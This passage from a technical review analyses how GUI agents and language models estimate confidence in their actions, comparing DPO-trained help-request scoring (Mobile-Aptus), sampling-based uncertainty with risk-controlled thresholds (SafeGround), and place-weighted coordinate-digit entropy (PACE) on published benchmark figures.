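4. If the agent's mark for a similar step is already on the right side of the threshold, they replace it with whichever mark from 1 to 5 is furthest from GPT-4o's.

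Suppose the agent scores a correct tap on a "Filter" button 3 when GPT-4o scored it 5, so the agent would have stopped to ask the user unnecessarily. The search finds a similar step in another shopping app, a tap on "Sort", which GPT-4o also scored 5. The agent gives that tap a 5 too, so the procedure creates a wrong answer by changing the agent's 5 to a 1. The preferred answer is then "tap Sort, 5" and the rejected answer is "tap Sort, 1". DPO makes the 5 more likely relative to the 1, in the hope that the agent will also score the "Filter" tap higher.

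The invented scores are always 1 or 5, because the score furthest from the label is always at one end of the scale. These pairs teach the agent to avoid wildly wrong scores, but they teach it little about the difference between a 3 and a 4, which determines whether the agent asks when the threshold is 4. Only the steps the agent actually misjudged supply pairs with realistic mistakes.

The search could also bias the training toward higher scores. OS-Kairos makes about five needless requests for each necessary one it misses. If it errs in the same way on the training data, most searches would start from steps the agent could have handled and would mostly find more steps of that kind. Most pairs would then prefer a high score to a low one. Training on them would raise the agent's scores overall, even if it learned nothing new about which steps are hard.

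The preferred and rejected answers also contain an action. When the agent's action on a similar step differs from the recorded one, the two answers differ in their clicks as well as their marks. Training on these pairs can therefore change the agent's clicks too, although Wu and colleagues write that they did not train its ability to generate actions.

### Fewer requests, more wrong actions

Wu and colleagues tested the agent after each stage on the OS-Kairos tasks. The first row is OS-Kairos itself.

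| Training | Request precision | Judgement accuracy | Requests per episode | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.75% | 86.87% | 1.59 | 95.90% |
| Plus DPO without the search for similar steps | 74.89% | 87.44% | 1.41 | 91.42% |
| Plus DPO with the search (Mobile-Aptus) | 84.83% | 88.62% | 1.06 | 88.62% |

The Mobile-Aptus paper concludes that DPO makes the timing of requests more accurate, noting that the share of needless requests fell by about half. But judgement accuracy rose by less than two points, while step success fell by more than seven. Task success also fell, from 88.20% for OS-Kairos to 68.32% for Mobile-Aptus.

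The paper does not give the numbers of needless and missed requests, but its percentages imply them. One set of whole numbers, with 853 steps in 200 episodes, reproduces every published figure for the two agents to within a hundredth of a point. That step count is roughly the test set's 1,054 screens minus one final screen per episode.

| | Supervised only | Mobile-Aptus |
|---|---|---|
| Needed help and asked | 225 | 179 |
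| Needed help but did not ask (missed request) | 19 | 65 |
| Asked needlessly | 93 | 32 |
| Rightly went ahead alone | 516 | 577 |

GPT-4o's marks are the same for both agents, so both columns add up to 244 steps that needed help. Needless requests fell from 10.9% of steps to 3.8%, and missed requests rose from 2.2% to 7.6%. The supervised agent asked for help at 92% of the 244 steps, and Mobile-Aptus asked at 73%.

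The change looks much the same if the episodes instead include all 1,054 screens, or 5.27 steps per episode. Needless requests fall from 8.8% to 3.1% of steps, and missed requests rise from 4.3% to 8.3%. The agent makes 67% of the needed requests, down from 83%.

DPO removed 61 needless requests but added 46 missed requests, a net gain of 15 correct decisions in 853. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because a split at least as uneven as 61 to 46 would occur about one time in seven even if DPO had no effect on accuracy.

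Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, gives a rough way to separate how well an agent recognises steps where it needs help from how readily it asks. The theory assumes that the agent's doubt follows two bell curves of equal width, one for steps that need help and one for steps that don't. The distance between their centres, d′, measures how well the agent tells the two kinds of step apart. It stays the same if the agent starts asking at a higher or lower level of doubt.

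The supervised agent asked at 92.2% of the steps that needed help and at 15.3% of the others, which gives a d′ of 2.4. Mobile-Aptus asked at 73.4% and 5.3%, which gives 2.2. With 5.27 steps per episode, the two values are 2.1 and 2.2. These differences in d′ are small enough to be noise. After preference fine-tuning, the agent appears to tell hard steps from easy ones about as well as before, but it needs more doubt before it asks. Because the scores have only five levels and the bell curves are an assumption, a modest real improvement is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

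Step success gives a check that does not depend on GPT-4o's marks. Wrong actions rose from 4.10% of steps to 11.38%, or from about 35 to about 97, while requests fell from 318 to 211. Mobile-Aptus therefore asked 107 fewer questions and carried out about 62 more wrong actions. If h is the burden of one question and L is the harm of one wrong action, the change is an improvement only when L is less than about 1.7 times h. That might be true of opening the wrong menu, but not of sending money to the wrong person. Counting missed requests by GPT-4o's marks instead raises the threshold to about 2.3 times h, which doesn't change the conclusion for payments.

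The same figures show that the agent's own actions changed. OS-Atlas, the underlying agent, got 38.64% of these steps wrong without help. Mobile-Aptus asked for help at about 25% of steps. Even if every request had replaced a wrong action, nearly 14% of steps would still have been wrong, but only 11.38% were. Mobile-Aptus must therefore have got some steps right without help that OS-Atlas had got wrong. This complicates the count of missed requests, because GPT-4o marked the actions that OS-Atlas took. When Mobile-Aptus acts correctly on a step that OS-Atlas got wrong, it is right not to ask for help, but the step is still counted in the table as a missed request. This cannot explain the drop in step success, which is measured on the actions the agent took.

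Wu and colleagues respond to the drop in step success by arguing that request precision and judgement accuracy are the right measures for an agent that can ask, because such an agent can raise its step success by asking constantly. But agents that seldom ask tend to score higher on request precision. Mobile-Aptus improves most on request precision and worsens most on step success, which is the pattern to expect from an agent that has become readier to act.

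### The other benchmarks and the phone test

Wu and colleagues also ran both agents on three older sets of recorded phone tasks, after using the OS-Kairos method to get GPT-4o's marks for each set. Each cell gives the OS-Kairos figure, then the Mobile-Aptus figure.

| Measure | AITZ | Meta-GUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request precision | 71.64% → 73.27% | 93.18% → 93.25% | 77.77% → 77.96% |
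| Judgement accuracy | 72.20% → 72.54% | 91.73% → 91.73% | 74.89% → 72.84% |
| Requests per episode | 5.78 → 5.42 | 4.28 → 4.28 | 2.93 → 2.75 |
| Step success | 87.54% → 85.82% | 96.36% → 96.41% | 79.78% → 75.81% |

The paper reports that both request precision and judgement accuracy improve on all three datasets, but judgement accuracy is unchanged on Meta-GUI and lower on AndroidControl. On Meta-GUI, where OS-Kairos asks for help almost all the time, DPO has few needless requests to remove. On AndroidControl, the same arithmetic as above gives about one fewer needless request and about three more missed requests per 100 steps.

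Greater readiness to act would explain the difference between the datasets. Only 29% of the steps in the OS-Kairos tasks needed help, so an agent that tends to act is usually right, and its judgement accuracy rises. More than half of the steps in AndroidControl needed help, so the same tendency lowers its judgement accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the line between necessary and unnecessary help is ambiguous on these three benchmarks. That could obscure a real gain, but it doesn't explain why step success fell by four points on AndroidControl.

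The team then gave both agents 50 tasks on real phones, with a person answering their requests. Mobile-Aptus made 0.64 requests per task and completed 62% of the tasks, while OS-Kairos made 0.96 and completed 70%. That is a difference of four completed tasks, which could easily be chance, though it goes the same way as the results on recorded tasks. Wu and colleagues put more weight on efficiency. Mobile-Aptus took 246 steps over the 50 tasks and OS-Kairos took 265, while a person needed 229. But an agent can save steps by ending a task early and getting it wrong, so the step counts would mean more if they covered only the tasks that both agents completed.

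Three measurements, made before and after DPO on the same steps, would settle whether it improves the scores:

- AUROC, which ignores how readily the agent asks and would rise only if the marks ranked right and wrong actions better.
- ECE, after converting each mark into the success rate of the actions that received it on separate tasks.
- A sweep through every threshold for both agents, comparing the wrong actions they make at the same number of requests.

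The sweep matters most in practice. If the supervised agent at a lower threshold makes as few wrong actions as Mobile-Aptus for the same number of requests, a user could get the same behaviour by changing one setting. Wu and colleagues report a sweep only for the finished agent. They also show that request precision rises as k, the number of similar steps they retrieve, goes from 0 to 10. They take this as evidence that the search works, but precision would rise in the same way if the agent became steadily readier to act as k increased.

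### What happens to confidence in text models

Researchers have measured the calibration of text models before and after preference fine-tuning. In most of this work, the preference pairs or rewards are based only on the answer, not on a confidence score, so the results show how confidence changes when it isn't trained directly.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in three ways on the same examples from seven question-answering, classification and arithmetic tasks. The first version was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the right answer. The second was trained by GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in HyperClick, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The third was trained by DPO, in which the model learned to prefer right answers to wrong ones.

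Confidence came from the model's token probabilities. For multiple-choice tasks, it was the chosen option's share of the total probability of all the options. For open questions, the model was asked whether its answer was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" against "No".

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.18% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
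| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.00% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.58% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.28% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

In Xie and colleagues' averages, reinforcement learning and DPO both left the model far behind the supervised version, but neither raised its ECE above the starting value. Only AUROC under DPO got worse. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the two methods degrade calibration and supervised fine-tuning restores it. They attribute the lower ECE to the rise in accuracy, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The starting model had also already been trained with GRPO and was overconfident, so the comparison cannot show how much of the miscalibration came from that earlier training.

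The DPO model was overconfident on a test of common-sense questions. When its answers were sorted by confidence into ten equal groups, nine groups had an average confidence of 100% to three decimal places, so no confidence threshold could separate the answers in those groups. Their accuracy ranged from 62% to 98%.

Supervised fine-tuning has the lowest loss when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data, so a model that sees one answer 70% of the time in some situation should learn to give it a probability of 70%. Reinforcement learning instead keeps adding probability to any answer that does slightly better than the others. DPO widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and only the pull towards the frozen copy limits how sure the model becomes.

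The content of the preference pairs seems to matter as much as the training method. The DPO model's AUROC fell most on arithmetic problems, from 0.773 to 0.629. The rejected answer for these problems was always an empty string. Training on these pairs teaches the model that giving an answer is better than giving none, but not which answers are wrong. Supervised fine-tuning also had an advantage beyond its loss function, because some of its examples required the model to judge whether its own answers were right. The DPO data included such items too, but as pairs.

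Other comparisons of model versions show similar results. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The version trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. OpenAI described a similar pattern in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The pre-trained model was well calibrated on exam questions, and later training reduced its calibration.

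### Pairs that prefer an answer to a refusal

Mobile-Aptus closely resembles earlier work on teaching chatbots to say "I don't know". In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model each trivia question ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. They then fine-tuned the model to answer the known questions and decline the others. Like OS-Kairos, it became too cautious, and 19% of all the questions were known ones that it declined to answer.

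They then applied DPO, using pairs that ranked the right answer above a refusal for known questions and a refusal above a wrong answer for unknown ones. Correct answers rose from 28.57% of all questions to 39.30%, while correct refusals fell from 46.19% to 38.59%, so their total rose from 74.75% to 77.89%. The supervised model had declined 84% of the questions it did not reliably know, and the DPO model declined 70%.

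On Natural Questions, a harder set of real search queries that was not in the training data, the same sum fell from 69.92% to 66.51%. The model knew only about 25% of these questions, against 45% of the trivia questions, so answering more readily did more harm. Cheng and colleagues give the same explanation, writing that preference optimization encourages the model to answer more questions. This is not surprising, since half of their method trains the model to prefer answers to refusals. Mobile-Aptus shows a very similar pattern on its own dataset and on AndroidControl, and its preference pairs that favor a 5 over a 1 work in much the same way.

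### Pairs that change only the score

A cleaner way to train a confidence score with DPO is to use pairs of responses that differ only in the score, so that the model has no reason to favour one answer over another. Two groups have tried this on text models, with different targets for the score.

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, trained three models to state a confidence that matched the probability they gave to the token of their answer. The researchers copied each model's answers to multiple-choice questions, replaced the stated percentage in each copy with the token probability, and marked the copy as preferred over the original. The training ignored whether the answers were correct, so the method can help a user only if the token probabilities are informative about correctness.

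Preference fine-tuning narrowed the average gap between stated and token-probability confidence from 9.9 points to 5.0 for Google's Gemma-2-9B, but widened it for the other two models. Mistral-7B's gap grew from 23 points to 49, and after training it stated a confidence between 40% and 50% for most questions. As the paper acknowledges, Gemma's improvement is partly suspect because nearly all of its confidences were already between 90% and 100%, and the training may simply have reinforced that.

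Preference fine-tuning changed the accuracy of the answers considerably, even though each pair contained the same answer twice. Accuracy rose from 47% to 64% for the small Llama model on one science quiz, and fell from 33% to 21% for Mistral on a test of common misconceptions. A model uses the same weights to choose an answer and to score it, so training one can change the other. This is the result most relevant to Mobile-Aptus, where the actions in a pair can also differ, so there is even less reason to expect the clicks to stay the same.

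Liu and Wang (2026, *Think Through Uncertainty*) used correctness as the target. Their model writes long answers as lists of factual claims, each with its own confidence. A checking system looks up each claim, and another language model rewrites the confidences that were too high or too low without changing the claims. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewritten version.

On FactBench, a test of factual accuracy, this raised the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648. The ECE barely moved, from 0.157 to 0.159, and the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.200 to 0.214. So the model became somewhat better at ranking its claims, but its scores were no better calibrated. On biographies, where the starting model was badly overconfident, the ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.195. These results make it plausible that DPO could also improve a GUI agent's scores, if its preference pairs were about those scores.

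Liu and Wang also tried HyperClick's approach, using GRPO with a reward for correctness plus a Brier score. Afterwards, about 95% of the model's confidences were above 0.9, and the AUROC reached only 0.620. They attribute this to the way GRPO compares whole answers. Two long answers differ mainly in what they claim, so the confidence part of the reward has little effect. Training on the Brier score alone gave an AUROC of 0.602, no better than before.

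This objection is weaker for GUI agents. A click has one position and one score, so two answers in a GRPO group can easily differ in confidence and little else. HyperClick's ratings separated hits from misses after such training. The objection may still hold for an agent that writes a long plan before each action.

### What DPO for computer skills measures

Many developers use DPO to make GUI agents more capable, training them on pairs of actions without scores. Judging by the text-model results, this could make an agent more certain of its actions without making it better at spotting the wrong ones. Studies of such agents mostly do not measure this effect.

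*UI-TARS* (2025) describes a training stage in which the agent practises on live tasks and receives corrections for its mistakes. DPO then trains it to prefer each corrected action to the mistaken one. *LPO* (2025) uses preferences to make clicks more accurate and evaluates the result by accuracy and by success on live websites. In *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* by Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o scored ten candidate actions for each screen. Each training pair ranked either the reference action above a poor candidate or a better candidate above a worse one.

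Luo and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS on these pairs. With a limit of 15 actions per task, its success rate on OSWorld rose from 6.91% to 9.33%. With a limit of 50 actions, the three trained versions scored 9.01%, 8.88% and 8.24%, compared with 8.83% for the original agent. Hardware failures interrupted some of the longer runs, which may have lowered those scores. Luo and colleagues report success rates but no measure of confidence. One typical failure they list is relevant to self-assessment, because the agent keeps repeating a wrong action despite clear signs that it has failed.

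*GUITAR* (2026), which maps the screens GUI agents pass through to diagnose where they fail, comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. It compares the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS after supervised fine-tuning with the version that also went through DPO. The two versions mostly failed in the same places. When the screens were ranked by failure for each version, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.913 across three tasks. DPO spread the failures slightly more evenly and lowered the error rate by 0.015 on actions that involve choosing among the options on the screen.

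These results only record failures, so they do not show whether the DPO version is more confident on those screens. If DPO raised the probability of the agent's actions everywhere but the agent still failed in the same places, it would make its old mistakes with more confidence. Recording both versions' token probabilities on the same tasks and comparing their AUROC would show whether this happens.

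## The case for computing confidence from the model's outputs and internals

A GUI agent's model produces token probabilities even if no one has trained it to rate its clicks. A developer can also run the model several times on the same screen, with some randomness, and see whether it keeps clicking in the same place. Researchers who favour these measurements use them to compute a confidence score instead of asking the agent how sure it is. They then use held-out clicks with known outcomes to set the level of uncertainty at which the agent must stop.

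*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (September 2026) provides some of the best evidence against asking agents how confident they are. Three open agents with seven or eight billion parameters rated their own ScreenSpot-Pro clicks from 1 to 10. The AUROC of these ratings was between 0.395 and 0.463, so wrong clicks tended to get higher ratings than right ones. A less direct method shows the model the click, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of a "yes" as the confidence. This method's AUROC was 0.760 and 0.736 for two of the agents but 0.435 for the third. None of the three had HyperClick-style training, so these results are evidence against asking agents without that training, but only weak evidence about agents with it.

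### Agreement among sampled clicks

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures the same screenshot and instruction can produce a different click each time.

*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) treats the overlap between a model's sampled answers as an implicit sign of confidence. The method samples 64 answers, gives every pixel one vote for each predicted region that covers it, and clicks in the area with the most votes. Accuracy rose by two to three points on average without any training. Agreement between answers therefore gives some information about where the target is. It may also indicate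 whether a given click is right, and *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) builds a confidence score on that idea.

SafeGround works as follows:

1. The model answers the same instruction ten times at temperature 1.0. The program picks one of the ten clicks at random as the one to carry out.
2. The program lays a grid of 14-pixel squares over the screen and works out what share of the clicks fell in each square.
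3. It keeps the squares whose share is more than 30% of the largest share, and joins neighbouring ones into regions.
4. Each region gets a score S, the average share of its squares. The program ranks the regions by score, so that S₁ is the highest. It also divides each score by their total, which gives proportions pᵢ that add up to 1.
5. Three measures of spread go into one uncertainty score, U.

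With M regions, the formulas are:

Ambiguity = 1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁

Entropy = −(1 / log M) × Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Concentration deficit = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

U = 0.2 × ambiguity + 0.2 × entropy + 0.6 × concentration deficit

Ambiguity is close to 1 when the top two regions have nearly equal scores. Entropy is 1 when all the regions have equal scores. The concentration deficit is the chance that two draws from the proportions pᵢ land in different regions. If there is only one region, the entropy and the deficit are 0, and the ambiguity is 1 − S₁ or 0.1, whichever is larger.

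Suppose the instruction is to save a file, and the ten clicks fall in two squares, six in one and four in the other. In the tight case the squares are side by side on the "Save" button, while in the split case one is on "Save" and the other is on "Save as".

| | Tight | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | one, S = 0.5 | two, S = 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Ambiguity | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.97 |
| Concentration deficit | 0 | 0.48 |
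| Uncertainty U | 0.10 | 0.62 |

In the split case, the agent is unreliable, because a click chosen at random from the ten has a 40% chance of opening the wrong dialog.

Averaging within regions can make U too high on wide targets. If eight of ten clicks fall along a search bar, two in each of four neighbouring squares, and the other two fall together in a square elsewhere, every occupied square has a share of 0.2. Both regions then score 0.2 and U is 0.70, which is higher than in the split case even though eight of the ten clicks agree. This would rarely happen on ScreenSpot-Pro's small targets.

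Wang and colleagues compared U with a simpler score, the average probability of the tokens in the answer. These are the AUROCs on ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Agent | Average token probability | SafeGround |
|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-3B | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.698 | 0.753 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.802 |
| GTA1-7B | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | not applicable | 0.779 |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | not applicable | 0.816 |

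The GUI-Actor models choose a position through attention over the image instead of writing out coordinates, so they have no coordinate tokens whose probabilities could be averaged. SafeGround still works on them because it needs only the clicks. Its lead over token probability is consistent but small for two of the four agents where the two can be compared.

Wang and colleagues also object that HyperClick cannot run at the time of use because it needs annotated target boxes. This is mistaken, since HyperClick uses the boxes only in training. Their experiments do not include HyperClick's ratings, so how a trained score compares with a measured one is still an open question.

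### From a score to a threshold

U is not a probability, so a value such as 0.62 is not enough on its own to decide whether to allow a click. SafeGround sets a threshold for U using held-out clicks whose outcomes are known. Wang and colleagues call this step calibration, but it only sets the threshold and doesn't change the scores.

The user first picks a risk level α, the largest share of wrong clicks to tolerate among those the agent carries out. For any candidate threshold τ, the program counts the held-out clicks with U at or below τ and the wrong clicks among them. Call these counts n and X. The observed error rate X / n might be low by luck, so the program replaces it with a cautious upper estimate called the Clopper–Pearson bound:

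R_upper(τ) = the largest R for which Pr( Bin(n, R) ≤ X ) ≥ 0.05

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent clicks that each fail with probability R. The bound is the highest error rate that would produce as few errors as were observed at least 5% of the time. It is about 28% if 20 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, and about 22% if 200 of 1,000 are wrong, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate. SafeGround then uses the highest threshold at which the bound does not exceed α, so that the agent acts as often as possible within that limit.

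The stated guarantee is that, with probability at least 95%, the error rate among accepted clicks will be no more than α. The 95% refers to random variation in the held-out sample. If many teams each collected their own sample and followed the procedure, at least 95% of them should get a threshold that keeps the error rate at or below α.

The guarantee holds only if the held-out clicks and the later ones are exchangeable. In practice, they must come from the same mix of screens, instructions and agent behaviour, and their order must carry no information. *UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent UI-Venus-7B hit 66.7% of the text targets on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 22.9% of the icons. A threshold set on both kinds together could easily fail in a drawing program where nearly every target is an icon. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati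 and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild failure of this type with a related method. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, regions meant to contain the target's centre 95% of the time did so 92.6% of the time.

Clicks within one task also depend on each other, since a wrong click changes the next screen. *CORA* (2026), which applies similar risk control to harmful actions by phone agents, notes that dependence over time and changing data make such guarantees harder to obtain.

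SafeGround's proof covers one threshold fixed in advance, but its algorithm tries every uncertainty value in the held-out set and keeps the highest one that passes. With hundreds of candidates, a bad threshold has more chances to pass by luck, though the effect may be small because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same clicks. Testing a fixed list of thresholds in a set order and stopping at the first failure would remove the problem. In the experiments, the average error rate over 100 random splits stayed below the chosen level for every agent. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the error rate was below that level in 95% of the splits.

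Even a perfect guarantee would cover only the average error rate over all accepted clicks, but the rule for when to ask needs the probability that each click is correct. Suppose an agent carries out 100 clicks at a risk level of 10%. Of these, 80 have low uncertainty and include 2 errors, and the other 20 have uncertainty just under the threshold and include 8. The overall error rate is 10%, as guaranteed. But if a wrong click is ten times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever the chance of success is below 90%, and those last 20 clicks succeed only 60% of the time. A correction curve fitted to the same held-out clicks would estimate a probability for each level of U, but without the guarantee.

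### What SafeGround achieved

The risk levels in the main results run from 34% to 50%, far too high for the payments that Wang and colleagues give as motivation. These agents miss about half of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets, and some of their wrong clicks have low uncertainty, so no threshold removes them. When no threshold meets the chosen risk level, the algorithm reports that the level is unattainable, which is much better than exceeding it without warning. For GTA1-7B, the 34%, 38% and 42% levels were unattainable.

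Low risk levels also need a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 2% of accepted clicks are wrong takes at least 149 accepted clicks, all of them correct. Wang and colleagues' main test held out 20% of the benchmark, about 316 clicks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B got 41.58% right, or roughly 131, so even a perfect uncertainty score that accepted only the correct clicks could not have certified a 2% level from that sample. An agent as accurate as GPT-6 Astra would have an error rate of about 7% before any threshold was applied, so much stricter levels might be possible.

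In the same test, the doubtful clicks went to a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini alone hit 53.28% of the targets and Holo1.5-7B alone hit 52.41%. Together they reached 58.66% at a risk level of 34%, the best result, presumably because they miss different targets. Gemini scored 53.44% when paired with Holo1.5-3B, hardly better than on its own, and 53.12% when paired with GTA1-7B at its first attainable risk level, slightly worse. Choosing which clicks to hand over clearly improves accuracy when the local model is about as good as its helper. When the local model is weaker, the main benefit is probably fewer calls to the expensive model.

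### The digits of a coordinate

Sampling ten clicks to judge one is expensive, and for agents that write coordinates as text the model has already computed something similar. Many of them place a click on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen, and write each digit as a separate token. Before it writes a digit, the model assigns a probability to every token it might write. The entropy of those probabilities measures its hesitation:

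H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v. The entropy H is 0 when the model is certain and about 2.30 when all ten digits are equally likely. A simple confidence score is the average entropy of the coordinate digits, and lower values mean more confidence.

*How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* points out that this average treats all digits alike, although they matter very differently. Writing 508 where 502 was meant moves the click by six units, probably within the same button. Writing 602 moves it by 100 units, probably onto something else. Place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE) therefore weights each digit's entropy by its place value vₖ, which is 100, 10 or 1:

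PACE = −Σₖ vₖ H(pₖ) / Σₖ vₖ

The minus sign makes a higher score mean more confidence. The hundreds digits get about 90% of the weight, the tens digits 9%, and the units digits less than 1%.

The paper illustrates this with two clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B in Stata, a statistics program. The tens-digit entropies below are calculated from the published averages. The last row leaves out the minus sign so that a higher number means more doubt in both averages.

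| Entropy | Correct click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Tens digit | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| Units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
| Plain average | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Weighted by place value | 0.35 | 1.90 |

For the correct click, the weighted average is (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 1 × 2.29) / 111 = 0.35. The model's predictions were concentrated around one rough location, and only the exact pixel was uncertain. For the wrong click, they were split between positions 100 units apart. The plain average ranks the correct click as more uncertain than the wrong one, and weighting reverses the order. When asked whether each click was correct, the model gave a probability of 98% both times.

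These are the AUROCs on ScreenSpot-Pro for the three main agents:

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGround, ten samples | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
| Average token probability, whole answer | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
| Plain coordinate entropy | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

Most of the improvement over the average token probability comes from using only the digits. An answer also contains reasoning and formatting, which the model writes with near certainty regardless of where it clicks. MAI-UI-8B's average token probability over the whole answer was 93.9%, but only 49.4% of its clicks were right. The weights add a further 0.010 to 0.031, and the gain for EvoCUA-8B could be due to chance.

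Using the whole distribution also beat using only the gap between the two most likely digits, which scored between 0.718 and 0.826. The paper uses this gap to compute an earlier signal from *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

In this table SafeGround does worse than average token probability, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. The two comparisons used different agents and scored different clicks. Here every method scored the greedy click, whereas SafeGround's original set-up scores a click picked at random from its ten samples. A random pick is more likely to be wrong when the samples disagree, so the original set-up should favour a score based on disagreement. A developer who plans to carry out the greedy click should probably give more weight to this later comparison.

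ScreenSpot-v2, which uses ordinary phone, web and desktop screens, is the more relevant test for today's agents because they rarely miss there. Weighting raised AUROC more on it, by an average of 0.066 across eight agents, against 0.019 on ScreenSpot-Pro, but the AUROCs were mostly lower. MAI-UI-8B hits 94.5% of the targets, and its PACE AUROC was only 0.596, so PACE did little to identify its few misses. EvoCUA-8B hits 91.0% and reached 0.803. If it stopped at the 10% of clicks with the lowest PACE, it would avoid 36.7% of its wrong clicks, against 29.1% with plain entropy, and about a third of the stops would be necessary. That is useful, but most of the wrong clicks would still go through.

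PACE is weaker on near misses. When a wrong click missed by less than 50 pixels, plain entropy ranked it better than PACE did for two of the three agents. Among EvoCUA-8B's clicks that fell in the same hundreds block as the target's centre, the tens digit was the most informative and the hundreds digit was the least.

The formula also overstates uncertainty near round numbers. When a model splits its probability between 499 and 501, its hundreds digit is uncertain, so PACE counts this as high uncertainty even though the two clicks are two units apart. A target 20 units wide contains a round hundred about one time in five. The paper presents the weights as a heuristic, since entropy isn't a distance in pixels. Sampling does not have this problem because it compares actual positions.

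PACE needs each digit position to represent a fixed distance. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which writes pixel coordinates that depend on the image size, weighting digits by place value lowered the AUROC slightly. Some models merge several digits into one token, which makes it impossible to assign place values. The paper recommends plain coordinate entropy in such cases. PACE ranks clicks but doesn't give probabilities, so it needs a threshold or a correction curve from held-out clicks. SafeGround's procedure would work for this because it accepts any score paired with known outcomes.

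### Doubt as a reason to look again

An agent that is unsure can look more closely instead of asking a person. *Entropy-Aware GUI Grounding*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that the entropy of the output tokens is strongly correlated with failed clicks. Its method uses this finding to improve click accuracy without any training, and the paper reports the best results to date on two grounding benchmarks. The correlation supports the same basic idea as PACE, but PACE applies that idea to deciding when to stop.

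UI-Zoomer has the model predict eight boxes around the target, then adds the average overlap between pairs of boxes to the average token confidence. If the sum is high, it accepts the box that agrees with the most others. Otherwise it crops the screenshot around the predictions, more widely when they are more scattered, and the model tries again on the enlarged crop. This raised UI-Venus-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.0% to 61.8%. The threshold was tuned separately for each model and benchmark, so one fixed in advance might do somewhat worse.

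Deciding when to zoom matters on easier screens. On ScreenSpot-v2, zooming in on almost every target nearly doubled the running time and lowered accuracy below the plain model's. The benefit of combining the two signals is less clear. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy was 60.81% with overlap alone, 61.10% with token confidence alone and 61.80% with both. With 1,581 items, these differences could be due to chance.

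An agent that always zooms provides another signal without extra model calls. *Zoom Consistency* (Kim and Chelikavada, 2026) measures how far the second click lands from the centre of the crop, which is where the first click was. A long distance suggests that the first click was off. The signal is weak, with an AUROC of about 0.60 for one agent and 0.59 for another. One reason may be that the distance mainly measures the first click's error, which the second click may have corrected.

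### Time, hidden probabilities and repeated mistakes

The most obvious drawback of repeated sampling is the computing time. An agent that matched the human average of about 68 steps per OS-Omni task and sampled ten clicks at each step would run its model about 680 times. Wang and colleagues reply that five samples give a useful score, ten improve on it, and fifteen add very little. PACE avoids the extra runs because it uses digit probabilities that the model computes anyway. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* suggests using PACE as a first filter, so that only doubtful clicks get the extra samples.

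A harder problem for PACE is that outside developers cannot compute it for commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. Kumar and colleagues found that OpenAI no longer provides them for its reasoning models, that Anthropic never has, and that Google switched them off for Gemini 3. SafeGround replies that sampled clicks are enough, although the developer then pays for every sample. The companies can see the probabilities and could pass on a score without revealing them, so the obstacle is commercial rather than technical.

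The most serious objection is that a model can make the same mistake every time. A measure based on agreement gives ten clicks clustered on the wrong icon the same confidence as ten clustered on the right one, and a model that is confident in the wrong hundreds digit gets a high PACE score. UI-Zoomer's failures include dense toolbars of small, similar icons, where zooming in did not help. *BAMI* (2026) examined 50 wrong clicks and attributed about 74% of them to systematic bias, meaning that the model had the relevant knowledge but still favoured the wrong spot. It attributed about 14% to missing knowledge.

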